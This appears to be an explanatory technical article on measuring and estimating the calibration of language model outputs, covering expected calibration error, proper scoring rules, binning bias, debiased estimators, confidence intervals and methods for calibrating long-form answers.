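# Calibration of free-text language model outputs: methods beyond multiple choice and self-assessment

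## What calibration means, and why free text makes it hard to define

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Each of its answers can come with a probability of being right, and the model is calibrated if these probabilities match how often the answers are right. For example, about 70% of the answers given a 70% probability should be right. Calibrated probabilities help users decide whether to accept an answer, check it, or pass the question to a person or a stronger model. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers worked out how to measure calibration for weather forecasts and for classifiers, which are programs that choose one label from a fixed list. Free text has no such list, so much of the work on calibrating it consists of deciding what the probability should refer to.

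The simplest case is an event that either happens or does not: it rains tomorrow, or this answer is correct. Confidence is the probability a method attaches to that event. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration by the condition

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

So of 100 answers with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. The condition applies to groups of answers. Whether a single answer with confidence 0.8 is correct is little evidence about calibration.

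### From the definition to a number

Confidence can take any value between 0 and 1, so a test set may hold only one answer at a given value, and nobody can estimate a frequency from one answer. The usual remedy is to sort answers into bins of similar confidence and compare, within each bin, the average confidence with the share of correct answers. A reliability diagram plots these pairs, confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal, and overconfidence puts points below it. The expected calibration error (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number:

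ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here n is the number of answers, nₘ is the number in bin m, and accₘ and confₘ are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. Suppose a model answers thirty questions and its confidences fall into three bins, with ten answers in each.

| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 10 | 0.3 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
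| 1/3 to 2/3 | 10 | 0.6 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 10 | 0.9 | 7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Each bin holds a third of the answers, so ECE = (0.1 + 0.0 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.10. The model is overconfident at the top and underconfident at the bottom, and the absolute value stops the two errors from cancelling. Bin choice matters, though. With all thirty answers in a single bin, the average confidence is 0.60, the accuracy is 17/30 or about 0.57, and the ECE drops to 0.03 without any change in the model. (Small samples add noise and bias of their own.)

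Some current models' confidence levels vary too little to plot much of a calibration curve. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question answering by AI agents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with 90 to 100% confidence in the condition labelled "clean". Its confidence in those answers averaged 98.5%, but only 82.9% of them were right. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the same condition.

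### Scores that reward honest probabilities

A model that gave a confidence of 17/30 to each of the thirty answers above would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence would be useless for telling good answers from bad ones. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, distinguish calibration from sharpness, which is how concentrated the forecasts are. They describe the forecaster's aim as making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

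Proper scoring rules cover both. A scoring rule takes a forecast and an outcome and returns a penalty. The rule is proper if a forecaster who believes the probability is q can do no better, on average, than to report q, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The Brier score is the squared error (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the true probability is q, the expected penalty works out to

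q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when p = q. The log score is −log p if the event happens and −log(1 − p) if it does not, and its expected value is also smallest at p = q. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. A wrong answer at confidence 0.99 receives a penalty of about 4.6 using natural logarithms, while the Brier penalty never exceeds 1.

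Squaring the error matters because the absolute penalty |p − y| rewards exaggeration. Under that penalty, a forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for reporting 1. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) write in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that Brier, in 1950, was the first to look for a score that forecasters could not exploit by being dishonest. They also warn that different proper rules can rank the same two imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data.

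If every answer in the table has exactly its bin's average confidence, the model's Brier score is 0.247. The forecaster who always says 17/30 scores 0.246, which is slightly better. Changing the three confidences to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 gives 0.230, which is better than either. Adjusting confidences on labelled data so that they match observed frequencies is called recalibration.

The Brier score reflects both calibration and sharpness, so it can mislead when read as a measure of calibration alone. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 frontier models to state their confidence on 200 four-option questions. The best model scored 0.103, and five did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence. Doing worse than that doesn't prove miscalibration, since a model that is right half the time and always states 50% confidence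 is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. But a calibrated model's expected score can't exceed 0.25, so Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score of 0.367 clearly shows that it is miscalibrated.

The standard way to recalibrate a classifier is temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores behind the model's probabilities by a single number, T. A T above 1 flattens the probabilities, and a T below 1 sharpens them. Researchers choose the T that gives the best log score on labelled validation data. Dividing by T doesn't change the order of the options, so the model's answers and accuracy stay the same.

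### The two convenient formats

Multiple choice and self-assessment both turn a language model into something like a classifier. In multiple choice, the prompt lists lettered options, one of them correct, and the researcher reads off the probability the model gives to each letter as the next token. In self-assessment, the model first proposes an answer. The researcher then shows it the question and the proposed answer in a second prompt and asks whether the answer is true or false. The probability the model gives to "True", known as P(True), serves as its confidence. In a simpler variant, the researcher asks the model to state its confidence as a percentage.

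Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, ran an early large study of both formats at the AI company Anthropic. They worked mainly with base models, which are trained only to predict text, in four sizes from 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Their multiple-choice questions came from collections such as BIG Bench and MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. For self-assessment, they used trivia, arithmetic, word completion, school mathematics problems and short programs.

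When the prompt listed lettered answer options, the largest models were well calibrated, even on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and with a few worked examples in the prompt, but got worse when models had to write out the chosen option in full. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" hurt both accuracy and calibration, because even the largest model avoided that option. This suggests that comparing listed options is easier than judging whether any of them is right.

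The models did better on true/false questions about given answers, and the largest was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. Judging its own answers was harder. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and tended to be near 50%. With twenty examples it became reasonably calibrated, and answers with P(True) above 50% were right much more often than answers overall. Showing the model five of its own attempts before it judged one of them also helped, though less for longer outputs (programs and written-out mathematics) than for short answers.

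These results describe base models from 2022, and hardly anyone chats with a base model. Companies put their models through post-training, which teaches them to follow instructions and to give responses people prefer, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Kadavath and colleagues tried one RLHF model and found it badly miscalibrated, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely repaired it on three separate tests. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured the damage on six newer open models using MMLU. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average and ECE by 0.13, and wrapping the question in the usual chat format added almost 0.03 more. The spread was wide: Llama 3.1 70B went from 0.06 to 0.11, and Gemma 3 4B from 0.06 to 0.42. (Their ECE counts the probabilities of all four options,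 while Kadavath and colleagues count only the top one, so the two sets of figures do not compare directly.)

Asking the post-trained models directly for their confidence did not fix their calibration. For Gemma 3 4B, the ECE of P(True) rose from 0.02 in the base version to 0.65 in the chat version. Part of the problem is that P(True) depends on whose answer it appears to be. It was on average 16 points higher when the same answer was in the model's own turn instead of the user's. Kadavath and colleagues had already suspected that models might be overconfident about their own samples.

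One possible reason for the difference is that base models are trained on the log score of the next token, a proper scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities, while preference training has no such reward. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports results consistent with this. It compared three models with the same ancestry and found that the preference-trained model was significantly miscalibrated, while the base model and a version fine-tuned only on example responses were better calibrated. The problem is not limited to multiple-choice questions. *BaseCal* (2026) found that post-trained models in three model families were worse calibrated than their base versions on free-form questions.

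Miscalibrated probabilities can still help separate right answers from wrong ones. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) tested 14 chat models on five multiple-choice datasets. Most were overconfident, and more accurate models were not reliably better calibrated (a correlation of −0.21, indistinguishable from zero). Yet right answers tended to have higher probabilities than wrong ones. This is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 50%. A model that assigns 0.9 to every right answer and 0.8 to every wrong one is miscalibrated but has an AUROC of 100%. GPT-4 Turbo reached 86%, and across the models AUROC rose with accuracy (a correlation of 0.83). Plaut and colleagues also let models decline questions when their confidence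 fell below a cut-off, chosen using only 20 labelled questions. When a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two, this raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score per hundred questions from 1.7 to 27.

Some of this ranking ability remains on much harder problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to state its probability of settling each one. For the 87 conjectures that remained after an audit, these probabilities had an AUROC of 0.714.

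### What breaks in free text

Suppose someone asks a model who Marie Curie was, and it writes:

> Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. With her husband Pierre she discovered polonium and radium, and she won the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics for discovering radium. She died in Paris in 1934.

Suppose also that a method gives this paragraph a confidence of 0.75. It is not obvious what has a 75% chance of being true.

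The probability of the text itself doesn't measure the model's confidence in the facts, because the model spreads its probability over every wording with the same meaning, such as the opening sentence and "Curie, a native of Warsaw, was born in 1867." If the paragraph had 60 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, the whole string would have a probability of about 0.002, however sure the model was of the facts. Adding up the probabilities of all the wordings with the same meaning is infeasible because the number of possible outputs grows exponentially with length, as Geng, Cai and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models*. Lettered options had hidden this problem. Kadavath and colleagues expected no calibration without them, since "Washington" and a longer phrase naming the same man would compete for probability. Different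 correct answers also compete. A model asked to name one element Curie discovered might split its probability evenly between polonium and radium, and so look unsure even though it is right every time.

P(True) avoids the problem of different wordings because the model estimates the probability that one given answer is true. But the answer still has to be simply true or false, and the paragraph is neither. Its last sentence gives the right year for Curie's death, 1934, but the wrong place, since she died in a sanatorium in the French Alps. The paragraph is false if every claim has to be correct, but mostly right if it is scored by the share of its claims that are correct.

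Scoring a text by the proportion of its claims that are correct requires splitting it into claims, and the score depends on the split. If every date, place and discovery counts separately, there are eight claims: her birthplace, her birth year, polonium, radium, the prize, the reason for the prize, her place of death and her year of death. Six are correct, so the score is 75%. If the text is split into four claims (her birth, the discoveries, the prize with its reason, and her death), two are correct, so the score is 50%.

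Someone also has to judge whether each claim is correct. Curie's 1903 Nobel Prize was for research on radiation, while radium figured in the citation for her 1911 prize. A strict judge would mark the stated reason wrong, but a lenient one would accept it, making the score under the finer split seven out of eight. Kadavath and colleagues could mostly automate judging because their trivia answers could be checked by string comparison. For a biography, the judge is a person or another model, and the judge's mistakes affect the measured calibration error. If many paragraphs scored like this example, a confidence of 0.75 would be perfectly calibrated under one convention and overconfident by 25 or even 75 percentage points under others.

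*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that calibration can still be measured despite these difficulties, though the reliability of any measurement depends on how researchers define the thing to predict. Existing methods define it differently. Calibration can apply to the probability a method gives to each score level an answer might earn, or to the forecast a reader makes after reading the text. It can also apply to a semantic class (a group of answers that mean the same thing) or to an atomic claim (a short statement that someone can check by itself). Rank-calibration requires only a ranking in which more uncertain texts are worse on average, and conformal factuality gives a guarantee about the text that remains after an algorithm removes the doubtful claims.

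## How uncertain a measured calibration error is

The thirty answers in the earlier table had an ECE of 0.10. A perfectly calibrated model with the same thirty confidences would also score about 0.10 on average, through chance alone, so this result is not clear evidence of miscalibration. On small test sets, the uncertainty in a measured calibration error can be as large as the error itself. This uncertainty is easiest to calculate when the questions are independent, every answer is plainly right or wrong, and every answer has one confidence, as in multiple choice and self-assessment.

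### Chance alone produces a calibration error

Suppose a calibrated model gives 50 answers a confidence of 0.75. On average 37.5 of them will be right, but 34 or 41 would not be surprising, and either would put accuracy 0.07 away from confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) uses the absolute values of these gaps, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel and the ECE is biased upward.

To see by how much, take a perfectly calibrated model that answers 500 questions. Its confidences fall into ten bins of 50 answers each, at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. In a bin with confidence p and n_b answers, the observed accuracy varies around p with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n_b). The average size of a normally distributed error is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. So the expected gap in the bin is roughly

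0.80 × √(p(1 − p)/n_b).

| Confidence in the bin | Standard error of the accuracy | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 0.031 | 0.025 |
| 0.15 or 0.85 | 0.050 | 0.040 |
| 0.25 or 0.75 | 0.061 | 0.049 |
| 0.35 or 0.65 | 0.067 | 0.054 |
| 0.45 or 0.55 | 0.070 | 0.056 |

The ten expected gaps average 0.045, which is the expected ECE of a model whose true calibration error is zero. The measured ECE varies between test sets with a standard deviation of about 0.011, so most sets of 500 questions would give this model an ECE between 0.02 and 0.07.

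The bias is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions. With the same ten bins, the expected ECE is about 0.10 for 100 questions, 0.022 for 2,000, and 0.0045 for 50,000. Using more bins increases the bias because each bin holds fewer answers. With 500 questions, twenty bins instead of ten would raise the expected ECE from 0.045 to about 0.063.

This bias is much smaller when the model's true error is large. If its accuracy is 0.20 below its confidence, noise makes the observed gap too small about as often as too large, and the errors average out. But if the model in the example were off by 0.02 in every bin, its expected ECE would rise only from 0.045 to 0.048, a difference too small to detect on a single test set.

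### How large the bias is for real models

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the bias for more realistic patterns of confidence. They fitted curves to the outputs of ten image classifiers and used them to generate artificial test sets, for which they could calculate the true calibration error. The usual ECE, with 15 equal-width bins, was most biased for perfectly calibrated models.

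Equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of answers, consistently gave less biased estimates than equal-width bins. Most of the classifiers' confidences were close to 1, so equal-width bins put nearly all the answers in the top bin and left so few in each of the others that their measured accuracy was mostly noise. Equal-mass bins are probably also less biased for language models with bunched confidences, such as GPT-5.6 Sol in the audit described earlier.

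The simulations also show that a small test set can establish little about calibration error. With 200 questions and equal-width bins, a measured ECE of 12% could correspond to a true error of 5% or 8%, depending on how the confidences were distributed. With a 5% false-alarm rate, detecting a true error of 2% took more than 10,000 examples, and with fewer than 500, only errors above 10% were reliably detectable. These detection figures are a rough guide because they assume evenly spread confidences and one family of miscalibration curves. ConfidenceBench has only 200 questions, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues compute its ECE with ten equal-width bins, warning that the results are sensitive to that choice. They also report Brier scores, which don't require binning.

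The bias can also lead researchers to choose the wrong recalibration method. Roelofs and colleagues compared three such methods on each of the ten classifiers. The method with the lowest error according to the usual ECE was also the best according to their closest estimate of the true error for only three classifiers. With an alternative estimator they propose, the two agreed for seven. This estimator uses equal-mass bins and adds more as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next, on the assumption that a sensible model is not less accurate when it is more confident. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses it for all its calibration measurements on language models.

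Binning can also make the error look too small. Suppose half the answers in a bin have confidence 0.6 and are right 70% of the time, while the other half have confidence 0.7 and are right 60% of the time. Both halves are off by 0.1, but the bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 0.65, so its measured error is zero. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that averaging within bins can lower the calibration error but never raise it, and that for any fixed set of bins it can hide nearly all of the error. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the measured error of one recalibrated classifier was about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that.

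Using more bins detects error that fewer bins miss, but it also adds noise. No estimator fully avoids this problem, because accuracy could in principle jump up and down between confidences that are arbitrarily close together. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) proves a version of this result. For any estimator and any test set size, some distribution of questions makes the estimate wrong by a fixed amount on average. Every usable method therefore has to assume that accuracy changes fairly smoothly with confidence. That assumption seems mild for most models, though nobody can check it from the data alone.

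### Subtracting the noise

The upward part of the bias is easier to remove if the gaps are squared. If a bin's true accuracy is a and its confidence is p, the expected squared gap is

(a − p)² + a(1 − a)/n_b.

The first term is the squared error that researchers want, and the second is sampling noise. The plug-in estimate, which simply averages the squared gaps, includes both. The debiased estimate, which Kumar and colleagues take from meteorology, subtracts an estimate of the noise from each bin:

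(acc − conf)² − acc(1 − acc)/(n_b − 1).

In the 500-question example, the noise term averages 0.0034, so the plug-in estimate of squared error also averages 0.0034, even though the model's true error is zero. The square root of 0.0034 is 0.058, which is larger than the ECE of 0.045 because squaring gives more weight to the bigger gaps. Chatterjee and Barber derive a similar average, about K/(6n) for a calibrated model with evenly spread confidences, K equal-width bins and n questions, which is 0.0033 for ten bins and 500 questions. After debiasing, the estimate averages zero.

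For the thirty answers in the earlier table, the plug-in estimate is 0.017 and the debiased estimate is −0.009. A squared error can't be negative, but its debiased estimate can be when the gaps in the table are smaller than chance would typically produce. Those thirty answers are therefore no evidence of miscalibration.

Debiasing also reduces the number of questions needed. Write B for the number of bins and E for the true calibration error. Kumar and colleagues ask how many questions it takes to estimate E² to within 50% with high probability. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the answer is of order

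- B/E² for the plug-in estimate,
- √B/E² for the debiased estimate.

The noise terms in the plug-in estimate add up to about B/n, so n must be large compared with B/E² for the noise to be small compared with E². Debiasing removes this systematic part and leaves random fluctuation, which partly cancels between bins. The theorems leave the constants unspecified, so they don't give a number of questions, but they imply that with 100 bins the debiased estimate needs roughly a tenth as many questions as the plug-in estimate. The results apply when no bin is too empty, which is another reason to prefer equal-mass bins. They also concern the error that remains after binning, so debiasing doesn't correct for errors that cancel inside a bin.

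Two newer estimators avoid bins. Chatterjee and Barber sort the answers by confidence, compute each answer's residual (1 if right or 0 if wrong, minus the confidence), multiply the residuals of neighbouring answers and average the products. For a calibrated model, the products average zero because each residual averages zero and is independent of its neighbour. A miscalibrated model tends to be overconfident on both neighbours or underconfident on both, so the products are positive on average. The estimator's expected value never exceeds the true squared calibration error and approaches it as the test set grows.

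In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) fit a recalibration function on part of the test set and measure how much it improves the confidences on the rest. An imperfect function captures only part of the available improvement, so on average the result is a lower bound on the calibration error. They compared 17 estimators on 176 classifiers of tabular data, drawing new labels from a known calibration curve so that they knew the true error. For the ordinary, unsquared error, most estimators that fit and evaluate on the same data were too high on 69 to 98% of the draws, compared with 13 to 34% for versions of V-ECE. For the squared error, V-ECE was more accurate than the debiased estimate but tended to be far too low, with a median of 37% of the true value. Many of these classifiers had true errors near 0.01, so the comparison mainly covers the range where every method performs poorly.

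### A confidence interval, step by step

Even a better estimate is a single number, which doesn't show which true errors are compatible with the data. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) provides an interval that does. The ℓ₂ calibration error is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. It is never smaller than the ordinary ECE for the same model, so the two figures aren't interchangeable. The method can handle a model's top few probabilities together, but the description below covers the case of one confidence per answer.

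One way to measure squared calibration error is to sort answers by confidence into bins of equal width and compute each answer's residual U. For an answer with confidence p, U is 1 − p if the answer is right and −p if it is wrong. The average residual in a bin is the gap between accuracy and confidence. The square of this average includes the products of different answers' residuals and the square of each residual.

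**Debiasing.** The products of residuals with themselves are always positive, even for a calibrated model, and they are the source of the bias. So the estimator leaves them out:

T = (1/n) Σ_b [1/(n_b − 1)] Σ_{i≠j} U_i U_j

The inner sum runs over pairs of different answers in bin b. In the top bin of the thirty-answer table, ten answers had confidence 0.9 and seven were right, so the residuals are 0.1 seven times and −0.9 three times. They add up to −2, whose square is 4, and the products of residuals with themselves account for 2.5 of that. Dividing the remaining 1.5 by the 90 ordered pairs gives 0.017, compared with the plug-in value of 0.04. When all the answers in a bin have the same confidence, this estimate equals the debiased estimate of Kumar and colleagues.

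**Two rates of convergence.** The usual interval is the estimate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error, but the standard error of T depends on whether the model is calibrated. It shrinks like 1/√n if the model is miscalibrated and much faster, like 1/(n√w), if it is calibrated, where w is the bin width. The same happens when estimating the square of an unknown mean θ by squaring the average of n measurements. If θ is not zero, a small error e in the average changes the square by about 2θe, which is of order 1/√n. If θ is zero, the error in the square is e², which is of order 1/n.

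For the miscalibrated case, Sun and colleagues estimate the variance from the bins. This variance has two parts, one for how much the squared gap differs across confidences and one for the randomness of right and wrong answers. For the calibrated case, they calculate the constant σ₀ from only the range of possible confidences. If confidences can range from 0 to 1, σ₀ is about 0.26.

**The treatment of zero.** The true squared error cannot be negative, so the method replaces a negative T with zero. If the usual interval's lower end is at least half the estimate, it stays as it is. Closer to zero the method adjusts the lower end, so that the interval respects the boundary without losing coverage. Whether zero itself belongs in the interval depends on a separate test based on the calibrated case. For a 90% interval, zero is included if

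T < 1.28 × σ₀ / (n√w).

Taking square roots of both ends gives an interval for the calibration error itself. In the 500-question example, the threshold is 0.0021, so a debiased calibration error below about 0.046 is compatible with perfect calibration. Because zero has its own test, an interval can exclude zero but include values arbitrarily close to it. For example, one image classifier's interval ran from just above 0 to 2.86%.

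The guarantee is asymptotic, and it assumes that accuracy varies smoothly with confidence and that the number of bins grows with the test set at a suitable rate. Simulations suggest that it also holds reasonably well on small samples. Sun and colleagues generated 1,000 artificial test sets of only 100 examples at each of many levels of miscalibration, and their 90% intervals contained the true error about 90% of the time. When they varied the number of bins, coverage fell below target only with ten bins and confidences concentrated near 1, as language models' confidences often are.

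With enough data, the intervals are narrow enough to compare methods. A network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, had a calibration error of 5.20% (interval 4.26 to 5.99%) after temperature scaling. The same kind of network trained with a different loss function had an error of 7.66% (interval 6.80 to 8.43%).

### Why the bootstrap covers too rarely

Researchers more often get error bars from the bootstrap. They draw n answers from the test set with replacement, recompute the calibration error, repeat this many times, and, in the simplest version, take the middle 90% of the results as the interval. Roelofs and colleagues focused on bias partly because they thought resampling could handle the variance. But in simulations by Sun and colleagues, when the calibration error was small, bootstrap intervals contained the true value much less often than they should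 have.

This happens partly because resampling with replacement usually puts several copies of the same answer in a bin. The product of two copies' residuals is a square, and therefore positive, which adds back the noise that debiasing had removed. In the 500-question example, the bootstrap results would centre on the plug-in estimate, which averages 0.0034, rather than on the true value of zero. The bootstrap works when an estimate responds roughly in proportion to small changes in the data. A squared gap near zero does not, which is also why T converges at two different rates. The problem fades when the calibration error is large.

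This can change whether a model is judged miscalibrated. For a classifier that predicts Alzheimer's disease from brain scans and demographic data, the debiased estimate of calibration error was 4.52%. The bootstrap interval was 2.97 to 11.30%, which suggests miscalibration, while the new method's interval was 0 to 8.27%, which does not. The estimate is near the bottom of the bootstrap interval, as expected if resampling pushes the results upward. The simulations are stronger evidence, though, because this classifier's true calibration error is unknown.

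Two other general-purpose methods, subsampling (which draws smaller samples) and the HulC (which splits the data into parts), covered the true error often enough, but their intervals were much wider. The bootstrap remains common. For example, *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) uses it to compare calibration on the worst part of a test set with calibration overall, and treats intervals that exclude zero as a sign of stable differences. Sun and colleagues did not test the smoothed, bin-free calibration measure used there, so their finding is only a reason for caution about such intervals.

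### Language models that state their confidence

In an appendix, Sun and colleagues applied the interval to four open language models. They asked each model to answer MMLU's business ethics questions, of which there are only 100, and to state its confidence in each answer. They used twenty bins.

| Model | Ordinary binned ECE | Significantly miscalibrated? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 37.26% | Yes |
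| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 13.92% | No |
| Qwen 3 8B | 9.02% | No |
| Qwen 3 14B | 7.20% | No |

With twenty bins and an average of five answers in each, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 14% by chance if its confidences were evenly spread. A measured ECE of 13.92% is therefore not clear evidence of overconfidence or underconfidence.

The 100 questions show that Llama 2 is miscalibrated, but they don't establish whether the last three models are calibrated. By the rule for zero, with 100 questions and twenty bins, a debiased error of up to about 0.12 is compatible with perfect calibration, so the test could easily miss an error that matters to users. The threshold may even be too high for these models, because its formula assumes that answers fall in every bin, whereas stated confidences tend to bunch at a few round numbers. When answers fall in only a few bins, a calibrated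 model's estimate fluctuates less, so a lower threshold would be enough.

The confidence a model states may also not fit the theory's definition. In the theory, confidence is the largest of the model's probabilities, which is at least 25% when there are four options. But a model that states its confidence sometimes gives a number near zero, for instance because the question is incomplete. Sun and colleagues treat the stated number as the top probability anyway. That is reasonable if the event is "this answer is right", but then confidence can range from 0 to 1.

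### What the interval covers

A 90% interval accounts for random variation in which test questions were sampled. If researchers drew many test sets from the same distribution of questions and computed an interval from each, about 90% of the intervals would contain the model's true calibration error on that distribution. An interval computed from business ethics questions does not apply to medical questions, or to the questions users will ask next year. A different prompt may also change the model's confidences and therefore its calibration error.

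The questions must be independent of the model's training data too. A model that has memorized the test answers can be right every time with a confidence near 1, which makes it almost perfectly calibrated on those questions, but its calibration on new ones may be very different. Sun and colleagues demonstrated this with an image classifier by mixing training images into the test set. The estimated error fell as the share of training images rose, and came very close to zero when the test set contained only training images. Large language models' training data may include much of what is publicly available, so this is a concern with public benchmarks even when the interval around the estimated error is narrow.

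The interval also doesn't account for choosing the method with the lowest measured error out of several. With free text, it also leaves out the judge's mistakes, the dependence between claims from the same answer, and the noise in confidences estimated from a limited number of samples. Sun and colleagues think their techniques might extend to Band and colleagues' reader forecasts and to rank-calibration, but have not worked out either extension.

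## Huang et al. (2024): confidence in each degree of correctness

A confidence of 70% in a long answer could mean a 70% chance that the answer is entirely right, or that the answer is certainly 70% right. Yukun Huang, Yixin Liu and colleagues (2024) set out to remove this ambiguity in *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models*. (A different Huang et al. (2024) introduced rank-calibration, which has its own section below.) If 100 answers have an average score of 0.7, 70 could be perfect and 30 worthless, or all 100 could be 70% right. A user who needs a perfect answer would usually get one in the first case but never in the second.

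Huang and colleagues replace the single confidence number with a probability for each score the answer might get. They mostly use six scores: 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. A model can express confidence that its answer is either perfect or worthless by assigning a probability of 0.7 to a score of 1 and 0.3 to a score of 0, or certainty that its answer is mostly right by assigning all the probability to a score of 0.8. Ordinary right-or-wrong calibration is the special case with only two scores.

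Correctness is also a distribution in this framework, because graders can disagree about a long answer. If an answer is graded three times and scores 0.8, 0.8 and 1, its correctness distribution puts probability 2/3 on 0.8 and 1/3 on 1. Calibration means that the confidence distributions match the correctness distributions across a whole set of answers.

### Scoring the answers

The experiments cover four tasks. ASQA has ambiguous factual questions, so a good answer has to cover several interpretations. QAMPARI has questions whose answers are lists, ELI5 has requests from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and CNN/DailyMail has news articles to summarize.

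For three of these tasks, GPT-4 grades each answer from 0 to 5 using a written rubric. On ASQA, a 5 requires an accurate answer that fully resolves the ambiguity, a 3 allows a few errors or omissions, and a 2 means that about half the facts are right. GPT-4 is also given a reference answer, with a reminder that other answers can be correct. It grades each ASQA and ELI5 answer three times, but each summary only once.

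To check this judge, three people graded 75 answers from ASQA and 75 from ELI5. GPT-4's scores correlated with theirs at 0.76 on ASQA and 0.72 on ELI5. For the usual automatic metrics, which look for the reference answer's facts in the text, the correlations were only 0.48 and 0.43. The human graders agreed with each other less on ELI5 than on ASQA. For summaries, Huang and colleagues relied on earlier research instead of repeating the check.

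QAMPARI doesn't need a language model as a judge because a program can compare the lists. The program calculates F1, which combines precision (the share of listed items that are correct) with recall (the share of correct items that the answer lists). Five correct items are enough for full recall.

### Two ways to get a confidence distribution

**Continuous self-evaluation (CSE)** asks the model to grade its own answer ten times, using nearly the same rubric as the judge but without the reference answer. The confidence in a score s is the share of gradings that gave that score:

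P(s) = (1/N) × (number of self-gradings equal to s), with N = 10.

Suppose a model grades its paragraph about Marie Curie ten times and gives it one 5, six 4s and three 3s. With each grade divided by 5, its confidence distribution is 0.1 on a score of 1, 0.6 on a score of 0.8 and 0.3 on a score of 0.6.

This is still self-assessment, with six grades instead of true or false, and it may have the same weaknesses. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models could give up to 60% confidence to their own wrong answers but near zero to the same answers when a user supplied them. CSE may avoid some of this bias, since its prompt describes the text as a student's answer. The spread of repeated grades also may not reflect the model's uncertainty about the facts. A model unsure whether it has described the right song should split its confidence between degrees of correctness near 0 and near 1, but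 it might give the answer a 3 every time.

**Pairwise self-consistency (PSC)** doesn't ask the model for a judgment of its answer. The model answers the question ten times, and the first answer is the one to be assessed. A program then measures how similar each of the other nine is to it:

P(s) = (1/N) × (number of comparisons with similarity s), with N = 9.

Similarity is harder to define for paragraphs than for short answers, so Huang and colleagues propose four measures and use one for each task.

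| Measure | How it compares two answers | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | A language model rates their overall similarity from 0 to 5 | ELI5 |
| Split | A language model checks which sentences of the first have a counterpart in the second | CNN/DailyMail |
| Claim | A classifier picks out factual claims in the first, and a language model looks for them in the second | ASQA |
| Named entities | A program counts how many names in the first also appear in the second | QAMPARI |

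In one of their examples, a model was asked which cities or municipalities are in the Philippine province of Basilan and listed seven names: Al-Barka, Basilan, Isabela, Lamitan, Tipo-Tipo, Maluso and Sumisip. One of its other answers contained five of the seven, a similarity of 0.71, which rounds to 0.8. Another contained four, a similarity of 0.57, which rounds to 0.6. Of all nine comparisons, one rounded to 0.6, seven to 0.8 and one to 1, so the confidence distribution over those three values is 1/9, 7/9 and 1/9.

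The program counted five of the seven names as correct. It rejected "Basilan", which was not on the reference list, and "Isabela", which did not exactly match "Isabela City". Precision is 5/7, recall is 1 because the answer has five correct items, and F1 is 0.83. That also rounds to 0.8, the score that had received most of the method's confidence.

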